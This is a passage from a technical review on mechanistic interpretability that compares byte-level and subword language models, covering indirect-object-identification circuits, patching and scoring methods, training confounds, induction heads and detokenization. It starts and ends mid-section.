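Detecting the repetition is harder on bytes. A head that attended to earlier copies of the current byte would find them constantly, since the letter "o" occurs five times in the sentence. At the second "J" the name could still be "Jane", and at the "n" it could still be "Johnny", so a model that reads from left to right cannot identify the name as "John" with certainty before the space. The final letter and the space are therefore the best candidates for positions where the model represents the repeated name as a whole. The spelling may be stored differently, since a head that outputs "Mary" letter by letter could copy each letter from its own position.

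The last step also changes, because GPT-2 small predicts the whole name at once, whereas a byte model predicts it one byte at a time. Once the byte model has written "M", a head that copies repeated text could complete the name from the earlier "Mary" without any information about which name was repeated. A test of the name movers should therefore focus on the byte where the two candidate names first differ.

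A search for studies of IOI in byte-level or character-level models found none, so the locations in the table are hypotheses. Architecture can also change this circuit, as well as segmentation. The review *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) describes a 370-million-parameter model with the Mamba architecture, which replaces attention with a running memory. It solves IOI by shifting names one position forward with a convolution and doing the key operations in the hidden state of its 39th layer. BYTE, the flat model of Wang, Luo and colleagues, also uses running memories and convolutions in most of its layers. If it solved IOI differently from GPT-2 small, the cause could be either the bytes or the architecture.

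### Patching one byte or the whole name

Suppose the researcher runs a byte model on the sentence above and patches in activations from a run on "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave a drink to". The two sentences differ only in which name is repeated, and both names have four letters, so their bytes line up. If the states at the second mention encode the repeated name, patching them should change the answer from "Mary" to "John".

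The researcher can patch all four bytes or only the last. Before the first layer, patching all four is the same as editing the text, so the answer will change if the model can do the task. Patching only the last byte turns "John" into "Johy", which should not have the same effect. If the model gathers the name at its last byte, then at some later layer, patching that byte alone should work as well as patching all four. The layer where this happens is more informative than whether either patch succeeds. If it never happens, the name may be spread over several bytes or gathered at the following space, which the researcher can patch separately.

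Hash embeddings confound this test in BYTE. One of the strings the model looks up at the "n" is the last five bytes, which are "John" and the space before it. The input at that position therefore already identifies the name, and a last-byte patch could succeed before any layer has combined the letters. A model without hash embeddings gives a clearer result.

Patching more bytes also disrupts the model more, and disruption alone can look like an effect of the patched content. Dahiya and Blondin (2026), in *Copying Before Suppression*, patched the second mention of the repeated name in Pythia, a family of open subword models with saved training checkpoints. Their source sentence had a third name, such as "Alice", at that position. In the fully trained 160-million-parameter model, the patch lowered the mean logit difference from 3.790 to −0.333, and random vectors of the same size lowered it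 to −0.336. The model evidently depended on the state at that position, but the name in the source made no visible difference.

A source that repeats "Mary" gives a stricter test, because random vectors can erase the preference for "Mary" but there is no reason to expect them to produce a strong preference for "John". A byte-level study would need a control with random vectors for both the last byte and the whole span. The researcher should also fix the candidate spans in advance, since choosing among them after seeing the results would make any match weaker evidence.

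The closest existing evidence comes from an experiment on general tasks. Wang, Luo and colleagues divided prompts into spans averaging about four bytes and made some layers of BYTE-1B work only on the average state of each span. Scores stayed close to normal when they did this in layers 21 to 27 of 28, while the same change badly hurt their subword model's performance in almost every range of layers. The byte model's late layers apparently don't need a separate state for every byte. But the experiment does not show that a whole name is available at its last byte, because each byte kept its own state from before layer 21 and the span boundaries depended on prediction difficulty.

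In a patch-based model, the researcher also has to check which patches contain the name. BLT can split a name across two patches or put it in the same patch as neighbouring text, and replacing a shared patch would change that text too.

### Scoring a name letter by letter

The logit difference compares two outputs at one position, so it cannot compare two names of several bytes each. The natural replacement compares the probabilities of the complete strings:

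string difference = ln P(right name | prompt) − ln P(wrong name | prompt)

ln P(name | prompt) = Σ over k of ln p(byte k | prompt and earlier bytes of the name)

For one-token names, the string difference equals the logit difference because the two probabilities have the same softmax denominator, which cancels. Dahiya and Blondin verified this numerically at every checkpoint they evaluated. The string difference therefore extends the old measure, and researchers can use it for both models in a comparison.

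An example with invented numbers shows why the first byte isn't enough. Let the right answer be "Mary" and the wrong one "Martin":

| Byte | Probability in "Mary" | Probability in "Martin" |
|---|---|---|
| M | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| a | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| r | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Rest of the name | y: 0.7 | t: 0.2, i: 0.9, n: 0.99 |
| Whole string | 0.479 | 0.122 |

Both names begin with "M", so the difference at the first byte is zero. The shared letters also cancel in the full comparison, which leaves ln(0.7/0.178), or about 1.37. The model clearly prefers "Mary", but a researcher who scored only the first byte would see no preference, and a patch that reversed the model's preference would seem to do nothing.

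Pairs with different initials, such as "Mary" and "John", avoid this problem, but a model could succeed on them by tracking only the letters "M" and "J". Pairs that begin with the same letters rule out that shortcut. A good set of prompts should contain both kinds.

The calculation also has to include the probability that the name ends. "Mary" is the beginning of "Maryland", so the probability of those four letters includes every case in which the model goes on to write "Maryland". Suppose the model gives a total probability of 0.6 to bytes that end the name, such as a space or full stop, after "Mary", and 0.95 after "Martin". The string difference becomes ln(0.7 × 0.6 / (0.178 × 0.95)), or about 0.91, so a third of the apparent preference for "Mary" came from ignoring how the name ends.

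This matters less for a subword model if "Maryland" is a separate token, because the score for "Mary" then already excludes most of the probability of "Maryland". Leaving out the ending would therefore distort the two models' scores by different amounts. To include the ending for the subword model, the researcher can add up the probabilities of all next tokens that would not continue the word.

Dahiya and Blondin have already scored whole names in a subword model. They built 120 IOI prompts with two-token names and summed the two tokens' log-probabilities. The fully trained 160-million-parameter Pythia model gave the correct name the higher total in 93.3% of prompts, with an average margin of 2.848. The researchers measured only behaviour in this experiment and did not repeat their patching on the longer names.

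### Very predictable bytes

The later letters of a name are often nearly certain, which affects how large an intervention's effect appears. Wang, Luo and colleagues found that 23.3% of text bytes had a loss below 0.001 bits in BYTE-1B. In SUBWORD-1B, the subword model they trained for comparison, the figure was 1.5% when they spread each token's loss evenly over its bytes. The difference comes largely from how tokens group the bytes. The figure is higher in other subword models, up to 10.5% in Qwen3-8B.

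A loss of 0.001 bits corresponds to a probability of about 99.93%. If an ablation lowers the correct byte's logit by 1 and leaves the others unchanged, the loss at that byte rises by about 0.002 bits. At a byte that starts with a probability of 50%, the same change raises the loss by about 0.9 bits, roughly 500 times as much. The ablation changes the logit by the same amount in both cases, but a researcher who measures loss would see almost no effect in the first.

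An average over all bytes mixes informative positions with many where even a substantial effect is barely visible, so a smaller average effect in a byte model than in a subword model does not by itself mean that the component matters less. For IOI, researchers can sum the effect over the whole name and also report it at the byte where the names diverge. For ordinary text, they can sum losses over the same words in both models to avoid comparing one letter with one token.

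### What else changes with the tokenizer

Even with the same prompts and the same measure, two models can differ for reasons that have little to do with how they segment text. A byte model has about four times as many positions to process as a subword model reading the same text, so it needs about four times the computation in a network of the same size. If both models process the same number of positions, the byte model gets through only about a quarter of the text. A context window of 2,048 positions also holds about four times as much text in the subword model. The subword model has many more parameters in its vocabulary, too.

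Wang, Luo and colleagues matched the two models in depth, width and number of updates, and gave both roughly the same amount of text per update. The table shows the result for the 1B models, with tokens converted to bytes at the study's average of 4.56 bytes per token.

| | BYTE-1B | SUBWORD-1B |
|---|---|---|
| Layers and width | 28 layers, 1,792 wide | The same |
| Updates | 80,000 | 80,000 |
| Positions per update | 1,048,576 | 262,144 |
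| Context | 8,192 bytes | 2,048 tokens, about 9,300 bytes |
| Text per ordinary update | 1.05 million bytes | About 1.2 million bytes |
| Output vocabulary parameters | About 0.5 million | About 88 million |
| Hash embedding tables | Four | None |
| Convolution width | 16 | 4 |

BYTE and SUBWORD are matched in the amount of text only during ordinary training. During the first 30% of updates, when BYTE processes four bytes per position, it trains on four times as much text per update. Wang, Luo and colleagues calculate that this stage multiplies the total text by 1.9, so BYTE would have trained on about 1.7 times as much text as SUBWORD overall. By their formula for training computation, BYTE also used a little over four times as much per update as SUBWORD.

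The extra computation seems to explain much of BYTE's advantage. BYTE reached a lower loss than SUBWORD when the models had equal parameter counts, but a higher loss when they used equal computation. Wang, Luo and colleagues also trained versions of SUBWORD that passed the text through the same stack of layers four times. These versions closed most of the loss gap and scored higher than the standard BYTE models on question answering.

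A circuit that appears in BYTE but not in ordinary SUBWORD might therefore come from extra computation rather than from reading bytes. The four-pass SUBWORD is a useful but imperfect control. BYTE uses its extra computation to process more positions, whereas four passes through 28 layers give the four-pass model 112 successive steps at each position. It could therefore run an algorithm that neither of the other models is deep enough to run.

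The versions of both models without hash embeddings or the four-byte stage are a closer match, although their convolutions still have different widths.

### Adding one effect of tokenization at a time

A byte model can also imitate one effect of a tokenizer while the rest of the model stays the same. Gigant, Peng and Quesnelle (2026), in *Decoupling the Benefits of Subword Tokenization for Language Model Training*, did this with a 1.7-billion-parameter flat byte model and measured its loss on unseen text. They tested these changes:

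- About 70 million extra input parameters, roughly what a vocabulary of 35,000 subwords would add, improved the loss only slightly.
- Combining every four bytes into one position for the first 50,000 steps let the model read four times as much text. After it returned to single bytes, it soon overtook the ordinary byte model.
- Marking where subwords start and end helped considerably while the marks were present. End marks helped more, because they reveal something about the next byte. Only start marks left a lasting benefit after the model lost access to them.
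- Numbering positions by subword instead of by byte helped while it lasted, but left no strong benefit afterwards.
- Averaging the loss per subword made almost no difference, and training the model to predict whole subwords made it worse.

At this scale, subword models seem to be efficient mainly because they process more text and have information about boundaries. But Gigant and colleagues did not look for circuits, and two models can reach the same loss with different mechanisms.

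The position experiment gave all the bytes of a subword the same position number, so a previous-token head that attends to "the current number minus one" would reach the previous subword instead of the previous byte. This could change the head substantially even if it has little effect on loss. Training two byte models that differ only in their numbering would show whether the distance between words, rather than the vocabulary, determines which kind of head forms.

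### TokSuite and a graded test

The best released models for this comparison are probably the 14 in *TokSuite* (Altıntaş, Ehghaghi and colleagues, 2025), each trained with a different tokenizer. They share an architecture based on Llama 3.2, with about a billion parameters outside the vocabulary. One takes bytes as input, using ByT5's vocabulary of 259 entries. Unlike ByT5, it has no encoder that attends to later text. All its layers use standard left-to-right attention, as in GPT-2, so researchers could look for the heads of the IOI circuit directly. Another model uses GPT-2's tokenizer, so the names from the original IOI prompts should still be single tokens.

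Altıntaş, Ehghaghi and colleagues also gave the same starting vectors to vocabulary entries that occur in several tokenizers. They matched the number of positions by training each model for 100,000 updates on sequences of 4,096 tokens. The byte model was therefore trained on about 100 GB of text, with a context of 4,096 bytes, and the model with Gemma 2's tokenizer on about 471 GB, with a context of about 19,000 bytes. They matched positions instead of text because models trained on the same text would need different numbers of updates, and training length strongly affects performance.

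The BYTE pair has nearly the opposite imbalance, because its byte model had far more computation and probably more text. If a difference between byte and subword circuits appeared in both pairs, it would be hard to attribute to either imbalance.

The byte model in TokSuite seems capable enough for such a test. It scored 0.782 on an English analogy benchmark, between the models with GPT-2's tokenizer (0.767) and Llama's (0.798), according to *No Single Tokenizer Feature Reliably Predicts Downstream Language Model Performance* (2026). A researcher would still have to check that it can do IOI before looking for the circuit. The other 13 models also provide a baseline, because if the circuit varies widely among subword models, a similar difference in the byte model would be weak evidence of an effect specific to bytes.

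A byte model and a subword model give only two points of comparison. In *Compute Optimal Tokenization*, Limisiewicz, Pagnoni and colleagues (2026) trained 988 versions of BLT that could provide more, with patches averaging 1, 2, 4, 6, 8 or 12 bytes. Adjusting the entropy threshold changes the patch length without changing the number of parameters. The team left out BLT's hash embeddings because the hashed strings could be longer than the patches. Every training example contained 8,192 bytes, so the amount of text in the context stayed constant.

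With such models, researchers could measure how a circuit changes as the patches grow. If a head finds the previous word by looking one position back, it should be most useful when patches are about as long as words, and should fail when each byte is its own patch. The role of a head that identifies words in some other way should change less. Testing six patch lengths would make it easier to tell a steady trend from a chance difference between two models.

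Computation and text still trade off. Training cost in the main network is roughly

C ≈ 6 · N · B / T

where N is the number of parameters, B the bytes of training text and T the bytes per patch. At equal cost and size, a model with eight-byte patches reads twice as much text as one with four-byte patches. A researcher who wants equal text has to compare models from different compute budgets. Limisiewicz and colleagues covered budgets from 5 × 10¹⁸ to 2 × 10²¹ operations and also trained 320 models on characters or subwords, so both comparisons may be possible within one study.

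### Equal loss does not make a matched pair

An apparently simpler approach is to ignore these differences and choose two models that predict text equally well. This is usually measured in bits per byte, the total loss on a text in bits divided by its length in bytes. Unlike loss per token, this measure does not improve merely because a tokenizer divides the text into more pieces.

Schaeffer and Koyejo (2026), in *Tokenizer Myths and Where to Find Them*, show that it still isn't neutral. Consider an untrained model that gives every entry in a vocabulary of size V the same probability:

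bits per byte = tokens per byte × log₂ V

A byte model has one token per byte and 256 possible values, so it scores 8 bits per byte. SUBWORD has a vocabulary of 49,152 entries and averages 4.56 bytes per token, so it scores 15.6 / 4.56, or about 3.4. Neither model has learned anything, but the subword model appears much better because its vocabulary excludes most random strings of bytes. Schaeffer and Koyejo found that untrained models scored lowest with a vocabulary of about 24,000 for English web text, 504 for Hindi and 117,000 for Russian.

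Training can reduce this head start, so the untrained case is extreme. But bits per byte also predicted task scores poorly among trained models. For 85 models with different tokenizers, the correlation was +0.02 on a grammar test, −0.30 on mathematics problems, and −0.22 and −0.28 on two programming tests. If bits per byte were a useful measure of quality, these correlations would be strongly negative, because lower loss should go with higher scores. Noise in the task scores explains part of why the correlations are weak, but the grammar test had the least noise and the weakest correlation.

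Schaeffer and Koyejo trace the problem to what the loss includes. The loss on a correct multiple-choice answer has three parts: one for giving any of the listed options, one for choosing the right option, and one for the particular way of writing it. Accuracy depends only on the choice. In 49 trained models, changing the tokenizer mostly changed the first part. Two models with the same bits per byte can therefore differ in how well they choose.

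The string difference for IOI measures only the model's preference between the two names, because the probability that it will write one or the other appears in both terms and cancels. A better matched pair of models would have similar accuracy and similar string differences on the same IOI sentences, with bits per byte also reported.

Training stage and chance also affect the results. Dahiya and Blondin found that Pythia models go through an early period in which they prefer the repeated name, even while their general loss is falling. Accuracy at the lowest point ranged from 14.7% to 36.3% across nine runs of the 160-million-parameter model that differed only in random seed, data order or starting weights. Researchers who compare one byte model with one subword model should examine several checkpoints of each, and preferably several training runs, before attributing a difference to the bytes.

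## Copying repeated text: induction heads without tokens

Copying a repeated passage requires no grammar or factual knowledge, so it is one of the simplest mechanisms to look for in a byte model. In subword models, researchers attribute much of this copying to the induction circuit, which compares whole tokens. Comparing single bytes would work poorly because most letters occur many times on a page. A byte model that copies text must therefore compare something larger than one byte.

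### How the circuit works

When a subword model reads "Mr D" after an earlier "Mr D urs ley", the circuit predicts "urs" in three steps:

1. A previous-token head in an early layer works at the first "urs". It attends one position back and writes the identity of "D" into the vector at "urs", in a part of the vector separate from the part that represents "urs" itself.
2. An induction head in a later layer works at the second "D". Its query encodes "D", and its keys encode what the first head wrote at each earlier position. Query and key match at "urs", where the record shows that "D" came before.
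3. The induction head copies the identity of "urs" from that position and raises its logit.

If x(t) is the token at position t, the induction head attends from t to an earlier position s when x(t) = x(s − 1), and then promotes x(s) as the next token. One layer of attention cannot do this. *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) explains that when "D" is followed by "urs" and then appears again, the second "D" and the first "urs" have no information in common until the first head links them.

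Olsson and colleagues define an induction head as an attention head that does two things on a repeated sequence of random tokens: it attends to the tokens that followed earlier copies of the current one, and it raises the logit of the token it attends to. In the models they trained, induction heads formed during a short period early in training, when the models also became much better at using earlier text. Ablating these heads in small models removed much of that ability.

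Later experiments on artificial tasks found the same arrangement. In *Gaussian Match-and-Copy* (2026), a small transformer's loss dropped at around step 200 of training, as its first-layer heads became previous-token heads and its second-layer heads became induction heads.

### Why one letter is not enough

A head that applied the same rule to bytes would attend to every position that follows an earlier copy of the current letter. The number of such positions depends on how often two letters agree by chance. If p(a), p(b) and so on are the letter frequencies of English, the probability is

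p(a)² + p(b)² + … + p(z)² ≈ 0.067

Cryptanalysts use this figure, the index of coincidence, to recognise English text in a cipher. It is higher than the 1/26, or 3.8%, expected if all letters were equally common, because a few letters such as "e" and "t" make up much of the text.

A stretch of 1,000 letters therefore contains about 67 accidental matches for the current letter. If neighbouring letters were independent, the expected number of accidental matches for the last k letters would be n × 0.067ᵏ, where n is the number of earlier letters:

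| Letters that must match | Accidental matches in 1,000 letters | In 8,192 letters |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 67 | 549 |
| 2 | 4.5 | 37 |
| 3 | 0.3 | 2.5 |
| 4 | 0.02 | 0.2 |

If the head matched on only one letter and attended equally to every match, the true source would get about 1/68 of the attention. The head's output would mostly reflect which letters tend to follow the current one in this text. Those patterns are close to the general patterns of English spelling, which the model can store in its weights.

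With three-letter strings, the expected number of chance matches falls below one for a short text. The 8,192-byte context of BYTE, the flat byte model of Wang and colleagues, requires four letters. Real text requires longer strings because its letters are not independent. About one English word in twenty is "the", so 1,000 letters contain this string roughly ten times, whereas the calculation gives 0.3 matches for an average three-letter string.

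Subword tokens also recur by chance. *Copy-Paste Language Models* (Godey and Artzi, 2026) reports that about 60% of the tokens in FineWeb-Edu, a popular training corpus, appear in the preceding context of up to 4,000 tokens. But a token like "urs" is rare enough to identify one passage, while even an uncommon letter usually is not. A typical subword token is also over four bytes long, so a head that matches one token compares more text than one that matches three or four letters.

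### Matching a longer prefix

One solution is to compare several bytes at once. Induction heads in subword models do something similar with tokens, and Olsson and colleagues often saw them approximately match several preceding tokens. In a replication published with their paper, Adam Scherlis of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, measured how much this multi-token matching matters in two-layer models. His team replaced each head's attention with an idealised pattern and checked how much this reduced the loss caused by ablating the head.

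For the previous-token head, exact attention to the previous token recovered 99% of the effect. For the induction head, attention to exact one-token matches and to the first token of the text recovered about 65%. Adding two-token matches recovered another 10%. Longer matches therefore helped even where one token was often enough, though about a quarter of the effect remained unexplained.

On bytes, the circuit would need records of several earlier letters at each position. Three heads could look one, two and three positions back and write what they find into separate parts of the vector. The induction head could then score each earlier position by the number of letters that agree:

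score(t, s) = β × (number of matches between the last k letters up to t and the k letters before s)

Because the softmax exponentiates the scores, each additional match multiplies a position's weight by e^β. With k = 3, a text of 1,000 letters has about 13 positions where exactly two of the three letters agree by chance. If β is 4, one full match has about four times the weight of all these partial matches combined, so the head doesn't need an exact rule to reject them.

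Transformers learn such matches on synthetic data. *Induction Heads Interpolate N-Grams* (2026) found first-layer heads that copy earlier symbols and a second-layer head whose attention increases with the degree of context match. *The Evolution of Statistical Induction Heads* (2024) trained two-layer models on sequences in which each symbol depends on the two before it. Models with three heads per layer learned to use single-symbol frequencies first, then pairs, then triples, with long plateaus between these stages. Models with one head per layer never did better than pair frequencies allow. A byte-level circuit may therefore need several previous-position heads where the subword circuit needs one.

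BYTE could match a longer prefix with fewer heads because its convolutions can carry the hash embedding of the last five bytes to the next position. An induction head could compare these vectors without a previous-token head.

### Matching words instead

The other solution is to build a representation of each word and compare those representations. After the second "Mr Dursley", such a circuit would find the first "Dursley", move to the word that followed it and copy that word as a unit. This requires more than the prefix method, because the model has to gather each word's letters in one place, find the next word at a distance that varies with word length, and then spell the word out while keeping track of the letters already written.

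Copying byte by byte and copying word by word should produce different attention patterns. A head that copies byte by byte should move one position through the source for each byte of the copy, which gives a diagonal line on an attention map. A head that copies words should keep attending to one source position, probably near the end of the word, while the model writes the whole word, which gives a vertical stripe for each word.

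Subword models appear to use both methods. *The Dual-Route Model of Induction* (Feucht, Todd et al., 2025) distinguishes token induction heads, which copy one token at a time, from concept induction heads, which copy a whole word or name. The idea comes from a psychological account of reading in which one route converts letters to sounds and another goes directly to word meanings. Some patients with damage to the first route may read "canary" as "parrot", keeping part of the meaning but losing the spelling.

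To find the heads, Feucht and colleagues built prompts in which a string of random tokens occurs twice. A word such as "waxwing", split into "w", "ax" and "wing", follows the first occurrence, and only "w" follows the second, where the prompt ends. They made a corrupted prompt with different tokens in the first half, so it contained nothing to copy. They took one head's output from the original prompt, at the last random token before the second "w", patched it into the corrupted run, and measured how much the probability of "ax" increased.

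A head that copies only the next token should supply "w" at that position, so an increase for "ax" suggests that the tested head supplied more of the word. To find token induction heads, the researchers replaced the word with random tokens and measured the probability of the first one. They tested every head in Llama-2-7b, Llama-3-8b, OLMo-2-7b and Pythia-6.9b, and found little overlap between the top-scoring heads on the two measures.

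The control for concept heads tested whether a head could also promote the second of several random tokens. Some heads did, but their largest effects were at most a third as large as for real names. The concept heads therefore seem to copy meaningful units rather than any two tokens in a row.

The two kinds of head also attended to different tokens. Before copying "windowpane", which is split into "window", "p" and "ane", token heads in Llama-2-7b attended to "window" and concept heads attended to "ane". Across heads in this model, the token-copying score correlated with attention to the next token to be copied (r = 0.63), and the concept-copying score correlated with attention to the last token of the name to be copied (r = 0.44). The division is incomplete, since one of the strongest token heads also attended to "ane".

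Feucht and colleagues then ablated the highest-scoring heads of each kind by setting their outputs to an average. The tasks gave the model a list of ten words followed by the start of a second list, which could contain the same words, their translations, or their synonyms or antonyms. In Llama-2-7b, the results were:

| Task | Without token heads | Without concept heads |
|---|---|---|
| Copying random tokens | Fails | Unaffected |
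| Copying English words | Unaffected | Unaffected |
| Translation, synonyms, antonyms | Mostly unaffected | Accuracy falls |

The models can still copy English words after either ablation because both kinds of head can copy them. With 32 token heads ablated, Llama-2-7b paraphrased a sentence that it would otherwise have copied exactly. Llama-3-8b rewrote a Python loop more compactly without changing its meaning. The two Llama models and OLMo gave similar results, but the effect of ablating token heads was less clear in Pythia.

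Another experiment suggests that concept heads carry meaning rather than spelling. The team took the heads' outputs from a prompt that translates a Spanish word into Italian and patched them into a prompt that translates a Japanese word with a different meaning into Chinese. Llama-2-7b then produced the Chinese translation of the Spanish word. *A Mechanistic Understanding of Pronoun Fidelity in LLMs* (Trinley, Alabi and colleagues, 2026) also describes two competing routes in subword models. One retrieves a person's occupation and pronoun as a unit, and the other repeats the most recent pronoun.

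The concept route seems more likely than the token route to carry over from subwords to bytes. A word has a last byte just as it has a last token, so a concept head could attend to much the same place, whereas a token head would have to match a prefix longer than one symbol. But the heads that gather a word's pieces would have more pieces to combine in a byte model, and Feucht and colleagues did not test one.

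Their score would also need adjusting. As with the names in IOI, a byte version could measure the first letter that differs between two words with the same beginning, such as the "p" in "windowpane" and the "s" in "windowsill".

### Copying in BYTE-1B

Wang and colleagues provide the closest look at copying in a byte-level text model. They gave BYTE-1B a prompt containing an instruction to copy a phrase, the phrase, a request to copy it, and the phrase again. They used ten phrases of six five-byte words, such as "quiet birds cross ocean waves daily". Each phrase is 35 bytes long with spaces and 30 without. They ran the whole prompt, including the repeated phrase, through the model in one pass, so the experiment recorded the model's attention during copying but did not test whether the model would write the copy itself.

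The model predicts each byte of the copy at the position just before it. The team measured the attention from that position to each byte of the source, averaged it over all ten phrases and all heads in a layer, and rescaled it to add up to 1 over the source and the separator before the source.

In the middle layers, attention concentrated on a few source positions near the ends of words, and several consecutive bytes of the copy attended to the same position. This happened even without spaces, so the attention was not simply tracking separators. Replacing the spaces with vertical bars, semicolons or the word "and" also left the pattern intact in layer 24.

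These maps look more like the stripes of word-level copying than the diagonal of byte-by-byte copying. They are also consistent with concept heads that attend to the ends of words, but the evidence for that is weaker than in the dual-route study. Averaging over all heads can hide a few that behave differently. For example, the map of a layer with both a byte-copying head and a word-copying head would show only a mixture. Rescaling hides how much total attention the source received. BYTE's layers without standard attention may also copy text through their running memories.

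Wang and colleagues also did not ablate any head during copying, so the model may not depend on the attention in the maps. *Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026), which looked for the training examples that promote induction heads in subword models, gives a reason for caution. Its method worked less well when it measured only whether a head attends to the right place, not what the head outputs. Wang and colleagues did intervene in the model in a separate test of late layers on averaged spans, but that test did not examine copying.

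Another problem is that the phrases contained real words, so BYTE-1B could predict many of the letters from ordinary spelling once a word had begun. Each word was also as long as the shortest string in BYTE's hash embeddings, so the input at the word's last byte already identifies the word. This alone could make that byte useful to attend to. Testing words of different lengths, nonsense strings and a version of BYTE without hash embeddings would help separate these explanations.

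### A pointer that copies bytes

Godey and Artzi approached copying from another direction, by building a copying mechanism into the model. Their Copy-Paste models have an extra output head that points to an earlier position and proposes the symbol found there. The final prediction mixes this proposal with the ordinary one:

p(next) = (1 − λ) · p_ordinary(next) + λ · p_copied(next)

λ = c · (1 − s)

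Here c is the probability the model assigns to a special "copy" entry in its vocabulary, and s is the share of the pointer's weight on a "nothing to copy" option. The model learns both from ordinary next-symbol training.

The main experiments used subword tokens, and the pointer improved the loss at every size tested. Godey and Artzi also trained byte-level versions with the same small transformer, which has about 107 million parameters on bytes. The comparison with the subword version is:

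| | Subword tokens | Bytes |
|---|---|---|
| Average c | 0.21 | 0.34 |
| Average s | 0.57 | 0.68 |
| Effective copying weight λ | 0.09 | 0.11 |
| Change in loss from adding the pointer | −0.031 nats per token | +0.001 nats per byte |

The byte model used the pointer at least as much as the subword model did, but its loss did not improve. The change in its loss is within the variation Godey and Artzi would expect between training runs, though they trained each byte model only once.

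Less training doesn't seem to explain the difference. The byte models were trained on 20 billion bytes, or about 5 billion tokens' worth of text. After that much text, the subword pointer had improved the loss by 0.040 nats per token, or about 0.010 nats per byte, and an improvement of that size would have been visible. Context length may have contributed, because both kinds of model processed 2,048 symbols at a time, which left the byte model only about a quarter as much earlier text to copy from.

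Godey and Artzi attribute the improvement in subword models mostly to the pointer getting around a problem in the output layer. This layer has to score tens of thousands of tokens from a vector of 576 numbers, and over 99% of the training signal is lost on the way back through it. The pointer gives the signal a second path. The byte model has only 257 possible outputs, so it does not have this problem. In a test where each sequence repeats a single symbol, ordinary models reached only 34% accuracy with a vocabulary of 512,000, while models with the pointer solved the task at every vocabulary size. Some of the difficulty subword models have with copying therefore seems to come from their vocabulary.

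In the byte model, the pointer seems to have added nothing useful to what the rest of the network could already do. This result does not show how the ordinary byte model copies. Godey and Artzi counted induction heads in their 1.7-billion-parameter subword models, using a sequence of 64 random tokens repeated once. They found 13 to 15 in the ordinary models but only 4 in those with a pointer. They did not report the same count for the byte models.

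### What has replicated at each level

The copying behaviour has replicated. After fine-tuning, BYTE-1B spelled out random strings such as "bdj" letter by letter with 100% accuracy, which requires copying the letters from the prompt. These strings are short, but models of biological sequences, which typically read one chemical unit at a time, also exploit long repeats. *In-Context Learning can distort the relationship between sequence likelihoods and biological fitness* (2025) gave two RNA models two copies of a random sequence, and their uncertainty about the sequence fell sharply. A reversed copy did not have this effect. *Genomic Next-Token Predictors are In-Context Learners* (Breslow, Mishra and Revsine, 2025) found that Evo2, a model trained mainly to predict the next letter of DNA, improved steadily at continuing abstract patterns as it received more examples.

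The evidence for the algorithm is good in small alphabets but indirect in byte-level text models. RNA has four letters, so a head that matched one letter would find about 250 accidental matches in 1,000 random positions. Matching five letters would still leave about one. Models that copy random RNA must therefore compare longer stretches or use some other information about alignment. The same study found that a protein model benefits from an imperfect copy and can find the right source without relying only on unbroken matching segments. This fits the approximate prefix matching that transformers learn on synthetic data. In byte-level text, the attention maps of BYTE-1B suggest word-level copying, but no experiment has separated it from prefix matching.

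The components have not been replicated in byte-level text models, and a search found no head-level induction scores for any byte-level or character-level language model. The nearest result comes from *Induction Meets Biology* (2026), which scored each head in protein models on whether it attends between matching positions in two copies of a sequence and whether it promotes the symbol it attends to. The study found attention patterns that closely resemble those of induction heads in language models. But these protein models fill in a masked position using context from both sides. A head can match the surrounding sequence and attend to the corresponding position in the other copy, so the circuit need not have the same two parts as in a model that reads from left to right.

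Researchers could run the test of Olsson and colleagues on the byte model in TokSuite, but they would have to choose the random sequences carefully. If all 256 byte values are equally likely, a sequence of 64 bytes contains only about 0.25 accidental matches for the current byte, compared with about four in 64 English letters. A head that matches a single byte could therefore pass the standard test and still be almost useless for copying English. Random strings of several hundred letters, drawn with English letter frequencies, would show whether the head matches enough context to find the right passage.

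## Building words from smaller pieces

To copy a word as a unit, a model first has to combine the word's pieces. Researchers call this step detokenization. A subword model does this in its early layers, forming one representation of the word, usually at the position of the last piece. A byte model receives even "the" in pieces, so it should need this step for every word. But nearly all the evidence comes from subword models, which receive most words whole. They may combine pieces only to turn an unusual split back into a token that their later layers can already use.

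### How two pieces become one word

*Inside the LLM Word Factory* gives the most detailed account of detokenization. It artificially splits words that a tokenizer stores as one token, so that Llama2-7B receives "poor" as "po" and "or", and uses the intact word as a reference. The paper scores each split by its canonicity, the cosine similarity between the state at the last piece and the state of the intact word, both taken at layer 30 of 32 (counting from zero).

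Canonicity also predicts whether the model's top next-token prediction will match the one it makes after the intact word. The two matched 78% of the time in the fifth of splits with the highest scores and 24% of the time in the lowest fifth. For example, when the model read "advanced" as "ad" and "vanced", it continued much as it would after the whole word, but when it read "advance" and "d", its predictions included "raft" and "iet", as if the "d" had started "draft" or "diet".

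To find out which components combine the pieces, the paper patches activations between pairs of words that share one piece. The model reconstructs "poor" well from "po" and "or", but "error" badly from "err" and "or". Since both words end in the same piece, any difference at that position must come through attention. Patching the attention output of layer 1 from the well-reconstructed word into the badly reconstructed one closed 53% of the gap between them, more than patching any other single component.

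Other pairs of words share the first piece, such as "folder" ("fo" + "lder") and "food" ("fo" + "od"). For these pairs, the same attention patch closed only 1% of the gap, because attention brings nearly the same signal from "fo" in both cases. Patching the output of the layer-1 MLP closed 53%. Attention therefore carries information from the earlier piece, and the MLP combines it with the last piece.

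The signal from attention is weak. Three heads carry most of it, and their output points only slightly towards the intact word, with a mean cosine of 0.053. As the paper scaled the MLP's output from zero to its normal strength, canonicity rose smoothly from 0.78 to 0.95. A dictionary lookup would either succeed or fail, so the MLP doesn't seem to use the signal to look the word up.

This division of labour may not carry over to bytes. A token from a vocabulary of 50,000 can hold up to 15.6 bits of information, while one of 26 letters can hold at most 4.7, so the piece "lder" narrows down the word much more than a final "r" does. In a byte model, attention would have to bring most of the information that identifies the word to the last position, and a weak signal from the preceding letter would not be enough.

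### Longer words and other models

Words split into more pieces take only a few more layers to assemble. *Inside the LLM Word Factory* patched the full state at the last piece, layer by layer, to find when it contained enough information to recover the word. In Llama2-7B, this closed 80% of the gap by layer 2 for two-piece words, layer 5 for three-piece words and layer 6 for six-piece words. The middle pieces relay information from the first. In five-piece words, each middle position matters for only two or three layers, about one layer later than the position before it. If this pattern extended to single letters, spelling a word out in bytes would require a few more layers, but not one for every letter.

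The paper found the same two stages in all twelve models it tested, from eight families, mostly within the first 6–30% of layers. Their depth depended on how the model encodes positions. Rotary encoding and ALiBi give attention access to the distance between two positions, whereas a learned absolute encoding gives each position number its own vector. The table shows the first layer at which patching closed 80% of the gap.

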